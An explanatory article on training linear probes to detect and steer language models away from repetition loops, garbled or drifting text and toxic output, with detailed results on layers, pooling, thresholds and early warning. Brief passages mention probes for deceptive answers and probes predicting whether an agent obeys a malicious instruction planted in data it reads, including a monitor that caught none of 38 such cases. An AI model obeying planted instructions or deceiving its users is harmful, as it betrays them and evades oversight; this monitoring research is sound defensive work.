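# Using learned probes to steer language models away from degenerate or unsafe text

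## What does it mean to steer a model away from degenerate text?

Probe-based steering is a way to keep a language model's output usable as the model generates it. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes to produce each next word, and estimates how likely the text is to be going wrong. The software running the model can then use this estimate to change the activations, or to discard a passage and generate another. Neither method changes the model's weights, the values set during training. Researchers have tried this kind of steering on repetition loops, garbled language, stories that wander off their subject and toxic comments, with mixed results.

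*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) describes an art installation in which a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, continues Joseph Conrad's sea novella without end, using its own recent passages as the text to continue. In one storm scene, men flail and scream, and then the prose collapses into the word "sailors" repeated over and over. Wei and colleagues also trained a probe that estimates the probability that each passage is degenerate and flags those scoring above 0.5. The flag doesn't change the text, so if the system keeps such a passage, the repeated word becomes part of what the model continues next. The system can instead shift the model's activations and have it try again, or discard the passage and generate a replacement.

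### What the probe reads and what steering changes

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, and a decoding rule picks one to add to the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. The procedure never revises an earlier token, so a mistake becomes context for whatever follows. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes loops as self-reinforcing and hard to leave.

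A language model turns incoming text into outgoing probabilities through a series of layers, 28 of them in the Typhoon model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of how the layers fit together. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The residual stream is the running total, made up of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token, which in the Typhoon model is a vector of 3,072 numbers.

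Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as an instrument for studying networks, a way to find out what a given layer makes easy to read. It is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

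s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is the constant and s is the probe score. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b so that the scores match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible.

Probes differ in how much text they treat as one example. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) normalise the activations and score every token separately, so their probe can raise an alarm in the middle of a response. The Typhoon probe averages the activations over a whole passage and returns one result. That suits a system that accepts or rejects whole passages, but would be of little use to one that has to intervene while the text is being generated.

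Steering exploits the additive design of the residual stream. Since every layer adds to the same vector, an outsider can add to it as well, and the later layers will process the sum as they would any other activation. The added quantity is a steering vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one by running the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. They then added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a new prompt:

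h′ = h + c·v

The vector v sets the direction of the change, and the number c sets its strength. Adding cv to the model's activations changed a continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult into a declaration of love. Other researchers use many examples and subtract the mean activation on bad text from the mean on good text, which gives a difference-of-means direction. Both methods apply the same vector to every text. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the vector's effect on the output therefore depends on the activation it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum.

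### The region to avoid

Turning a probe's score into a decision requires a threshold, τ. The region to avoid is the set of activations that the probe scores above τ, and all other activations are allowed. A linear probe's score exceeds τ exactly when w·h + b exceeds ln(τ / (1 − τ)), so the boundary is a flat surface that divides the activation space in two. At τ = 0.5, the boundary is where w·h + b = 0. Raising τ shifts the boundary without tilting it, because its tilt depends only on the weights w.

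Those weights come from labels, so the region also depends on the labels and is not a fixed feature of the model that a good enough probe would eventually find. When Wei and colleagues used only clean passages written by the model as good examples, their probe called 70% of Conrad's own prose degenerate because none of it had been labeled good. When they added his paragraphs to the good examples, the region's boundary moved.

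Even careful labels contain choices that another project would make differently. Under the written instructions for labelling the Typhoon passages, a shipwreck and a rescue that Conrad never wrote are acceptable because a story may develop, but snow in the China seas is not. Such choices have more serious consequences when the labels are for toxicity. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) relied on Perspective API, a widely used automatic scorer, and warned that such tools overestimate toxicity in African American English and in text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A probe trained on those scores will probably place some harmless sentences in the region to avoid, and a steering method that uses the probe will push the model away from writing them. High accuracy on held-out examples does not rule out this problem, because their labels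 come from the same scorer.

### Broken text and unsafe text

The word "degeneration" has two uses in this literature. Holtzman and colleagues meant output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. A year later, Gehman and colleagues used "toxic degeneration" to mean models producing racist, sexist or otherwise toxic language, sometimes from harmless prompts. For 48% of the non-toxic prompts they tried, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. A toxic sentence may be grammatical and relevant, unlike the row of sailors, which is no longer a story.

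Besides loops, broken text includes garble, where words fuse or are misspelled; drift, where the text stays fluent but leaves its task; and breaks of role, where a chatbot replaces the narrator. In one Typhoon passage that drifts, the chief mate trudges through knee-deep snow. In a passage that breaks role, the model refuses to write about self-harm and gives the number of a crisis line. Wei and colleagues rightly count that as a failure of the story. A safety team training a probe on harmful content would label the same passage a good example, so its probe and a probe for broken text would have to score the passage in opposite ways.

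Results for unsafe text do not carry over to broken text, or the reverse, even though probes, vectors and thresholds work the same way for both. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an older open model, away from toxicity, its average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score, which is based on how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer LLaMA-3 both changes were much smaller (0.114 to 0.108, and 6.3 to 6.7). Steering OPT therefore made its text safer but also moved it some way towards being broken. A toxicity score alone would have hidden this, because a polite sentence that repeats forever is not toxic. Results also differ between kinds of broken text. When Wei and colleagues used their probe to reject and redraw passages, the gain was more than three times as large after breaks of role as after incoherent language.

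### Pushing, gating and filtering

A probe's output can guide generation in three ways. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) described two of them, using a classifier both to rank finished samples and to find a direction in which to move the model's internal state.

The weights w of a linear probe provide a steering direction. They form a vector with the same number of entries as the activation, and moving the activation against w lowers the probe's score faster than any other move of equal size. Many systems instead use a difference-of-means direction computed from the same labels, which may not point the same way as w. The probe has learned which activations accompany bad text, but only an experiment can show whether moving the activation along either direction improves the text. Dathathri and colleagues warned that their method, left unchecked, quickly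 produces unrealistic text that satisfies the classifier, so they added a term that keeps the output close to what the unmodified model would have written.

Gating uses the probe's score to decide whether to steer, or how strongly. The steering vector itself may come from another source. Gating is attractive because most text is fine and unnecessary steering can only disturb it, but the gate has to act in time. De Negri and colleagues define the onset as the first token of a failure, and note that only an alarm before the onset leaves room to stop, steer or redraw before any of the failure appears. If the gate opens in the middle of a loop, steering has to pull the model out of a context already full of repetitions.

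Filtering leaves the activations unchanged. The system generates a continuation, scores it, and either keeps it or generates another. It may also generate several at once and keep the best. Filtering avoids the damage that pushing the activations can do to the text, though a system can also filter steered candidates, as the Typhoon installation does. Filtering uses computing time on text that is then discarded. It can also only choose among the candidates generated, so when the probe flags all of them, the system has to use the least bad one.

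### Steering and control

Much of the literature uses "steering" and "control" as synonyms, but Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, distinguish them. They define steering as biasing the model towards a desired outcome without guaranteeing it, and control as keeping the activations or outputs within a set specified beforehand. Turner's method is steering, because it adds the same vector whether or not the text needs it and never checks the result. LiSeCo changes an activation only if the probe places it outside the allowed region, and then makes the smallest change that brings it inside.

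The guarantee covers the activations at the layers where the method intervenes. It would extend to the text only if the probe's reading held at every point the activations can reach and training learned that reading perfectly. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that such conditions rarely hold in practice. In their experiments, stricter limits on the probe score lowered the share of toxic and negative continuations fairly steadily, but even the most extreme settings did not bring it to zero. They also used the method to switch models from English to Spanish. On familiar material, a separate language classifier gave the output of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. On prompts made of computer code, the average was 0.29, although the method imposed the same constraint on the activations. So by their own definitions, the method controls activations and steers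 text. Similarly, a strict filter can guarantee that no passage scoring above the threshold gets out, but a reader may still find that a passage it lets through is broken.

### How the problem came back

Holtzman and colleagues brought broad attention to degeneration when GPT-2 was the model to study. They showed that searching for the most probable continuation produced loops, while sampling freely from all the model's probabilities produced gibberish. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. It changes the decoding rule and leaves the activations alone. In the same year, Dathathri and colleagues used gradients from a small classifier to adjust the model's internal state at every token. Gehman and colleagues found this method among the most effective at reducing toxicity in GPT-2, though it did not eliminate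 it and took 14 seconds per generation, compared with 0.2 for the unmodified model. Steering vectors computed in advance, like Turner's, avoid that delay. Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, until the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and had them always choose the most likely next token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. Choosing tokens more randomly removed most of the loops, but the small model's responses remained much longer than its teacher's, and Pipis and colleagues call the remedy a stopgap. Work from 2026, including that of De Negri and colleagues and *Circular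 Reasoning* (2026), returns to the activations to look for signs of a loop before the first repeated word.

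## How is a probe trained to recognise degeneration?

Researchers use ordinary supervised learning to train a probe to detect signs of failure in a model's activations. They collect text from the model, label it good or bad, record the activations behind it, fit a classifier, and test the classifier on text not used in the fitting. They make most of the decisions that shape the probe before fitting, when they choose its examples. The Typhoon installation is a useful case because Wei and colleagues document these choices closely, including one that went wrong.

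### Collecting and labelling passages

A probe's training data has to include degenerate text. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the opening paragraph of the novella Typhoon and had it continue the story, up to 150 tokens at a time. A system prompt confined the story to the ship and its crew and forbade the model to address the reader. In some runs the model wrote freely. In others the researchers pushed it towards calm or storm, through the prompt or through its activations, to match the weather in the book. Degenerate passages were common under every method. They made up 44% of passages when only the prompt set the weather, 50% when nothing did, and 65% under the simpler of two steering methods.

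Those rates come from an LLM judge, a separate language model instructed to label text. Wei and colleagues had about 144,000 passages, far too many to label by hand, so they used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in two stages. It first judged whether each passage was degenerate. They instructed it to disregard tone, since a dead calm and a hurricane are both intended, and to accept recurring waves and darkness but not recurring words. In the second stage, it named the kind of failure in each flagged passage or withdrew the flag. The kinds of failure fall into three classes: narrative drift, such as a scene in which Kael and Lyra watch twin moons set; incoherence, which includes loops and garbled text; and assistant behaviour, the breaks of role described earlier.

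Wei and colleagues used rule-based screens to check a sample of these verdicts before training on them. The sample had about 500 candidates for each class and 501 apparently clean passages, with a cap on how many could come from one run. One rule looks for capitalised words within two letter changes of a character's name, such as "MacWhirre". Another looks for words found neither in a dictionary nor in the novella. A clean passage had to pass every screen. A passage could enter the incoherence class only if a rule also found repetition in it or the judge had labelled it mainly as garble.

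A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, then compared each surviving candidate with a written description of its class. It rejected 11% of the drift candidates, 12% of the incoherent ones and 16% of the assistant ones, but 28% of the clean ones, presumably because a single overlooked fault disqualifies a clean passage. A final check by hand removed 49 more, and the researchers kept 250 passages per class. They also matched the clean passages to the degenerate ones in intended storminess. Otherwise, if most of the degenerate passages had come from storm scenes, a probe could have scored well by detecting storms instead of degeneration.

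A probe that scores individual tokens also needs a label for where the failure starts. De Negri and colleagues, who study repetition loops in ordinary chatbot answers, had their judge quote the words at which each loop begins, then located those words among the tokens. Human reviewers who checked the test responses confirmed 97% to 99% of the judge's verdicts that a response was degenerate, depending on the model, but kept the judge's starting point in only 74% to 92% of the confirmed cases. Most of the verdicts they overturned concerned lists or brute-force searches, where the text repeats a template but each line adds something new.

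### Choosing a layer and pooling the tokens

A model produces an activation at every layer for every token, but a probe needs one vector per example. Researchers usually choose the layer by training a probe at each one and comparing the results, as Wei and colleagues did at all 28 layers of their model. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random bad example higher than a random good one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

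AUROC can be a poor guide to the choice of layer because it can be high at every layer. On Apertus-8B, which has 32 layers, De Negri and colleagues found an AUROC above 0.96 at every layer they probed. They then measured how many of the 256 tokens just before a loop each probe flagged, and the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many as the probe at the worst. Using this second measure, they chose layers near the middle of Apertus and Llama-3.1-8B, but layer 5 of Mistral-7B. The best layer therefore depends on the model and the probe's intended use.

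The choice of tokens matters as much. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compare the common ways to turn a sequence of activations into one vector. Mean pooling averages them, max pooling keeps the largest values, and last-token pooling keeps only the final activation. Softmax pooling takes a weighted average, and an attention probe learns the weights during training. The Typhoon probes use the mean. For a linear probe and a passage of S tokens, this has a simple consequence:

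w·h̄ + b = (1/S) Σₛ (w·hₛ + b)

The probe scores a passage by averaging the totals for its tokens. In a 150-token passage, a 15-token burst of garble contributes only a tenth of the tokens being averaged, so the sound prose around it can outweigh it. Max pooling would be more likely to catch the burst, but a single odd token could then cause the probe to flag a good passage. Averaging seems a reasonable choice for drift and assistant behaviour, which usually affect a whole passage.

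The LessWrong post *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different* illustrates how much a probe's result can depend on pooling. It trained probes on the Typhoon model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to recognise deceptive answers, then replaced the test answers with a fixed one-sentence template. The replacement raised the AUROC from 0.22 to 0.43 for a probe that averaged the whole response, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.39 for one that averaged only the last four tokens. This is one small experiment on deception, not on broken text. Still, because the same edit had opposite effects, an AUROC means little unless the report also states which tokens were averaged.

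### Fitting and testing the classifier

Logistic regression, the method behind the Typhoon probes, looks for the weights w and constant b that make the cross-entropy as small as possible:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Here N is the number of examples, sᵢ is the probe's score for example i, and yᵢ is 1 if the example is degenerate and 0 if it is good. Confident errors add the most to the sum. A degenerate passage with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one with a score of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

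A good fit to the training data proves very little, because a linear classifier with more adjustable numbers than examples can almost always separate two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe on this model has 3,073 adjustable numbers, while the final Typhoon data set has 1,529 passages: 750 degenerate ones, 250 clean ones and the 529 paragraphs of the novella. Wei and colleagues ran a random-label control on another of their probes, which estimates how stormy a passage is. On passages left out of the training, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the artist's ratings. When they retrained it on shuffled ratings, the correlation was 0.01.

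For the degeneracy probes they used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the rest, and rotating until every passage had been used for testing. They kept all passages from one run in the same fifth because the model writes each passage from the ones before it, so passages in a run share names, scenes and turns of phrase. If passages about Kael and Lyra had appeared in both the training and test data, a probe could have scored well by recognising their story. De Negri and colleagues likewise keep all ten responses to a prompt together.

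Under this test, one overall probe and three single-class probes reached AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.998. These figures hold for new runs of the same installation, but may not hold for another model, another novel or a much longer context. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. Text that a model generates from its own output over thousands of steps may be just as difficult.

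### Why the probe rejected Conrad

The probe that called 70% of Conrad's prose degenerate, as described earlier, had only Llama's clean passages as its good class.

Both classes in the probe's training data came from Llama, so the probe learned whatever distinguishes Llama's clean prose from its broken prose, which is not quite the difference between human and machine writing. Conrad normally uses rare words and long, winding sentences, which are signs of trouble in a small model's output. His first sentence, for example, gives his captain a "physiognomy" that is "ordinary, irresponsive, and unruffled". The probe had probably learned how closely a passage resembles Llama's usual fluent style. That resemblance goes along with quality among Llama's own passages, but in other text it mostly shows where the text came from.

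Whether a human or a machine wrote a text is also very easy to read from activations. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, recorded the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human and machine-written articles. The two groups overlapped in the first layer, but from about layer 6 onwards a straight line could separate them on a two-dimensional plot. Linear probes needed only 10 to 100 training examples to come close to their best performance. A probe trained to detect quality will therefore use this difference between human and machine text whenever the quality labels correlate with it.

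Wei and colleagues repaired the probe by adding all 529 paragraphs of the novella to the good class. This linked a passage's origin to its label. About two thirds of the good examples are now Conrad's and none of the bad ones are, so a probe can gain accuracy by recognising Conrad. When the bad examples are compared with clean Llama passages alone, the AUROCs run from 0.86 to 0.99, below the headline range, which is consistent with some such gain. The probe scores only Llama's text during generation, so the lower range is the better guide to how it will perform. Adding damaged human prose to the bad class, such as Conrad with phrases looped or words scrambled, would weaken the link between origin and label.

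Probes for unsafe text show the same weakness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one classifier was 99.5% accurate on held-out examples from its own data sets but recognised only 29% of the requests in HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful ones. The paper then tested the classifiers on harmful requests rewritten as harmless ones of the same form. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Depending on the model and the data, the classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests, so they had learned to detect the phrasing of the harmful data sets more than harmful content.

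Adding more good examples does not fix this. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested it on spam detection. With ten or fewer spam messages, training on 1,750 legitimate messages instead of only as many legitimate messages as spam raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 or more spam messages, the extra legitimate ones made no difference. The Typhoon probes had 250 passages per class, well above that number, and a different kind of good example helped them. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the real messages, but expanding it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. They suspect the probes began to fit the style of the model that wrote the messages, which would be another case of a probe learning where text comes from.

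### What a loop looks like from inside

Although a probe can learn many shortcuts, there is good evidence that loops, at least, have an internal signature of their own. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan et al.) introduces a set of 700 problems that tend to trap reasoning models in loops, including square roots to hundreds of digits, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. Some responses end in numerical loops, where a string of digits repeats endlessly, and others in statement loops, where whole sentences repeat. The paper examines both kinds in two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B.

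The first signal examined was the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token is certain. Entropy fluctuates during normal reasoning. At the start of a loop it drops abruptly towards zero, which means the model assigns a probability close to 1 to each token it repeats.

The activations settle in the same way. Duan and colleagues took a token that recurs in each cycle, such as the "But" that opens a repeated sentence, and compared its activation with the one from the previous cycle. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As the loop continued, the similarity approached 1 and the distance between the vectors approached 0, which means that the model was increasingly repeating its internal computation as well as its text.

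The regularity of the looping state makes it easy to classify. Linear classifiers separated looping from normal states with 99.1% accuracy for numerical loops and 99.8% for statement loops in the 14-billion-parameter model, and with 99.8% for both in Qwen3-8B. They used single activations for numerical loops and the average activation of a sentence for statement loops. More flexible classifiers, including a small neural network, did no better, which suggests that a linear boundary is enough. Drift may have no comparable signature, since a passage that moves from a ship to a snowfield can be as fluent and varied as one that stays on the ship.

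Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which each layer of a transformer draws information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. In the models they studied, most of the weight goes to the first few tokens, almost regardless of their content, and to roughly the last 128, so the weights form a V when plotted along the context. This pattern is harmless while the recent text is varied, but once a repeated sentence fills the recent stretch, the model draws mainly on copies of that sentence to predict the next token. It assigns a higher probability to continuing the copy, which adds another copy for it to draw on.

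Statement loops tend to follow a dead end in the reasoning, marked by a cluster of words like "Wait" and "But" that receive unusually high attention. Numerical loops tend to start in calculations that correctly produce repeated digits for a while, such as a long row of zeros.

Much of this account rests on observation. Duan and colleagues compared attention in responses that looped and responses that did not, but they did not alter the attention weights to see whether that would break a loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), which studies models with some of their weights removed, gives more direct evidence for one step of the account. In one test, the researchers wrote a context that repeats a single sentence. The model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens rose quickly to near their maximum, consistent with what Holtzman and colleagues found for repeated phrases. Because the researchers supplied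 the repeated sentences, the repetition must have caused the rise, but the test does not show whether it did so through attention to recent tokens.

### Detection after the fact

An accuracy of 99% on states from inside a loop is less impressive than it sounds, because the loop is already visible in the text by then. De Negri and colleagues tried a rule that uses neither the activations nor the words. It flags the last token of any response that reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens, as every looping response in their data does. On Apertus, the rule's AUROC was 0.9990, against 0.9994 for a trained probe. The rule can't prevent loops, since it fires only when the response has reached the limit. A detector can therefore have a near-perfect AUROC and still fire too late to help, so whether probes detect loops earlier has to be measured separately.

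Late detection matters less in the Typhoon installation, which can inspect a finished passage and discard it. The doubt there is about the test data, because every Llama passage in the cross-validation had passed the judge, the screens, the second model and the check by hand, which removed most of the ambiguous cases. In later experiments on unfiltered continuations, the same judge rated about one in five of the passages that the probe let through (those scoring below 0.5) as degenerate.

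Correcting a loop by changing the activations is a harder problem. If Duan and colleagues are right about attention, the repeated text in the context largely causes the looping state. Even if a steering vector moves the current activation back across the probe's boundary, the model will draw on that text again for the next token.

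## Can a probe warn before the text goes wrong?

If a probe warned before the first repetition, the system could intervene before the context contained a loop for the model to copy. The self-reinforcement described earlier starts with the first copy. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the model studied, one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens.

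*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examined models that listen and talk at the same time. In one of them, PersonaPlex, the word that came to dominate a loop was becoming more frequent before the loop began. So there may be an early signal for a probe to detect, at least in some models.

Direct evidence that acting early helps is positive but limited. *Circular Reasoning* took 50 statement loops from each of eight reasoning models and inserted an instruction to conclude, either after three repetitions or at an earlier alarm. With up to 4,000 further tokens, the earlier instruction raised the share of responses that completed their reasoning by 2 to 8 percentage points, or one to four responses out of 50. At shorter limits, two models did slightly worse with the earlier instruction.

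### Classifying, detecting and warning

De Negri and colleagues distinguish three tasks for a monitor, which they define as a probe or other scorer combined with a threshold. In response classification, the monitor gives one verdict on a finished response, as the Typhoon probe does for a passage. In failure detection, it raises an alarm once the failure is under way. In early warning, it raises the alarm before the failure begins.

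*LoopGuard* detects repetition by checking recent output for a low share of distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of very confident predictions. It acts only if these signs persist, so a brief, harmless repetition does not trigger it. By then the repeated text is already in the context, and LoopGuard has to delete it from the model's stored record of that context. On its own benchmark, this cut the share of runs that looped by more than 90 percentage points. A late alarm can therefore still be useful if the system can undo what the model has written, but a system that can only influence the next token needs the alarm earlier.

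### A budget for false alarms

A monitor could warn of every loop by raising an alarm on every response, so a count of early warnings means nothing without the rate of false ones. PREWARN, the evaluation protocol of De Negri and colleagues, fixes that rate first. The tester chooses a false-alarm budget β, the largest share of healthy responses on which the monitor may raise an alarm, and then finds the lowest threshold that stays within it on a validation set:

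τ* = min{τ : A(τ) ≤ β·N}

Here N is the number of healthy validation responses, and A(τ) is the number of those with at least one token scoring τ or higher. The tester then applies this threshold unchanged to new responses.

The false-alarm budget applies to whole responses rather than individual tokens, so it is much stricter than it looks. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. A probe that scores every token makes up to 4,096 checks per response in De Negri's data. To stay within a 5% budget on that data, a monitor that flagged tokens at random could flag only about one in 10,000.

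Calibration also requires enough healthy examples. By Gao's calculation, certifying a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent ones, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 1% rate takes 299. De Negri's validation set has 364 prompts with ten responses each, and thresholds set on it for a 5% rate flagged 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy test responses. But when Gao tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction planted in the data it reads, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced 19% to 20% on the test cases.

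### Scoring and training for early warning

With the threshold fixed, PREWARN compares each alarm with the annotated onset. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged loops in which the first alarm precedes the onset. The lead is the median number of tokens between the first alarm and the onset. PREWARN also measures the share of tokens flagged in a warning window, the 256 tokens just before the onset. A monitor can raise this share by flagging tokens everywhere, so it has to be compared with the share flagged before the window.

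De Negri and colleagues train their probes specifically to warn. The training label for token t is

yₜ = 1 if t ≥ o − 256, otherwise 0

where o is the position of the onset. The last 256 tokens of still-healthy text therefore count as positive examples, which pushes the probe to look for whatever precedes a loop and not only for the loop. On Apertus, a probe trained with a label that turned positive at the onset itself had an early-warning rate of 54%. Moving the label 256 tokens earlier, with training windows of the same size, raised it to 66%.

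The comparison covers two kinds of probe, frozen and adapted. A frozen probe reads activations the model already computes, so it adds almost no computation. An adapted probe uses low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the weights of the layers up to the one it reads. The adapters reshape the activations to make the warning easier for a linear probe to detect. Because the model that writes the text must stay unchanged, an adapted probe runs on a modified copy of those layers, which processes the text a second time.

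### Results on three models

In the experiments, three open chat models (Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) responded to mathematics problems, instruction-following tasks and similar prompts. Loops occurred in 3.2% of the test responses from Apertus, 7.8% from Llama and 8.6% from Mistral. The table gives the results at the 5% budget, with the adapted and frozen probes reading the same layer.

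| Model | Probe | First alarm before onset | Median first alarm | Warning window flagged | Earlier text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | frozen | 66% | 172 tokens before | 19% | 6% |
| Apertus | adapted | 70% | 214 tokens before | 52% | 35% |
| Llama | frozen | 59% | 137 tokens before | 9% | 3% |
| Llama | adapted | 66% | 236 tokens before | 49% | 24% |
| Mistral | frozen | 26% | 108 tokens after | 3% | 5% |
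| Mistral | adapted | 31% | 76 tokens after | 15% | 14% |

The probes raised an alarm at some point on nearly every looping response, so the percentages in the third column cover almost all the loops. Some alarms would come early by chance. When random alarms under the same budget hit a looping response, they came before the onset 25% of the time on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral. The frozen probes' rates were higher by 41, 25 and 9 percentage points, respectively.

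On Mistral, the frozen probe flagged the warning window no more often than the text before it, which suggests it detected no sign of the approaching loop. One reason may be that Mistral's loops start early. A typical loop began about 400 tokens into the response, compared with about 800 on Apertus and 1,100 on Llama, so there was less text in which a sign could appear.

Even on Apertus, false alarms outnumber timely warnings because most responses are healthy. Out of 1,000 responses like those in the test set, about 32 would loop, and the frozen probe would warn of about 21 of them in time. It would also raise an alarm on about 54 healthy responses. At a 1% budget, it would give about 13 timely warnings and 14 false alarms. Whether either tradeoff is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm and how much that harms a healthy response.

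The budget also changes when alarms arrive. At a 1% budget, the frozen probe's median first alarm came after the onset on all three models, by 38 tokens on Apertus and 250 on Llama. At 10%, it came 253 tokens before the onset on Apertus and 368 before it on Llama, but still 57 tokens after it on Mistral.

De Negri and colleagues also tested monitors that need no training and use only the text or the model's confidence. None warned much more often than random alarms at the 5% budget. A measure of repetition can't register anything until the first cycle is complete, and the model's confidence rises only once there is an earlier cycle to copy. Their failure to warn early is the best argument for using activations, since a simple count of repeated phrases already works well for detecting a loop under way.

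### Why AUROC hides the difference

A probe could have a near-perfect AUROC and produce any of the results in the table, including Mistral's. Researchers usually compute AUROC for whole responses from each response's highest token score, ignoring where that score occurs. In a looping response, it normally occurs deep inside the loop. The length rule from the previous section has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, even though it can never warn before the text goes wrong.

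De Negri and colleagues demonstrated the problem by altering the scores of three Apertus probes in two ways that leave the AUROC unchanged. In one version they shuffled the token scores within each response, and in the other they kept only the highest score and set the rest to the minimum. At a 1% budget, the early-warning rate was about 95% for the shuffled scores and 1% to 2% when only the highest score was kept. Shuffling is useless in practice because it moves scores from inside the loop to before the loop starts, but the comparison shows that a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 could warn of almost every loop or almost none.

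AUROC is also a poor guide to choosing between probes. Across 27 ways of training them, ranking probes by AUROC on the validation set agreed only weakly with ranking them by how much of the warning window they flagged on the test set (a rank correlation of 0.33). When the validation ranking also used how much of the warning window they flagged, the correlation was 0.94.

Probes for other failures can also have a high AUROC but poor detection at a low false-alarm rate. One of Gao's probes for agents had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed a planted instruction.

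### What the adapters add

Low-rank adapters more than double the share of the warning window that a probe flags, but they raise the early-warning rate by only 4 to 7 percentage points. Most of the added flags fall in responses that already had an early alarm, and many are far from the onset. On Apertus, the adapted probe flagged 35% of the text before the warning window, up from 6%.

Flags raised long before a loop are hard to interpret. On Apertus, adapted probes flagged text more than a thousand tokens before a loop more often than they flagged healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions. That would fit responses showing recognisable signs of a problem long before they loop. On Llama, healthy responses that ran long enough were flagged just as often, so the adapted probe may partly be measuring length. This is a risk for both models, because loops typically start after a healthy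 response would have ended, and a probe could gain accuracy just by detecting that the response is still going.

For a system that needs a single alarm, the frozen probe provides most of the benefit without the second pass. The adapted probe makes more sense if the system needs a reading at every token, for instance to adjust steering strength continuously.

### Unfamiliar prompts and useful repetition

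The frozen probes warned less often on competitive programming and medical reasoning, two sources that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training. The early-warning rate fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Random alarms would have reached about 20% on Mistral, so the probe did worse than chance there.

Part of this drop may come from the threshold rather than the probe. On the new sources, the frozen probes raised false alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses, though they were allowed 5%. Their early-warning rates were similar to those on familiar prompts with a 1% false-alarm limit (43%, 18% and 8%). Recalibrating the threshold on healthy responses from the new sources might recover some of the lost warnings.

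Adapted probes performed better on average, but their results varied by type of prompt. One Llama probe warned before 95% of the loops in programming answers but only 2% of those in medical answers, so an average across prompt types can hide a near-total failure on one of them.

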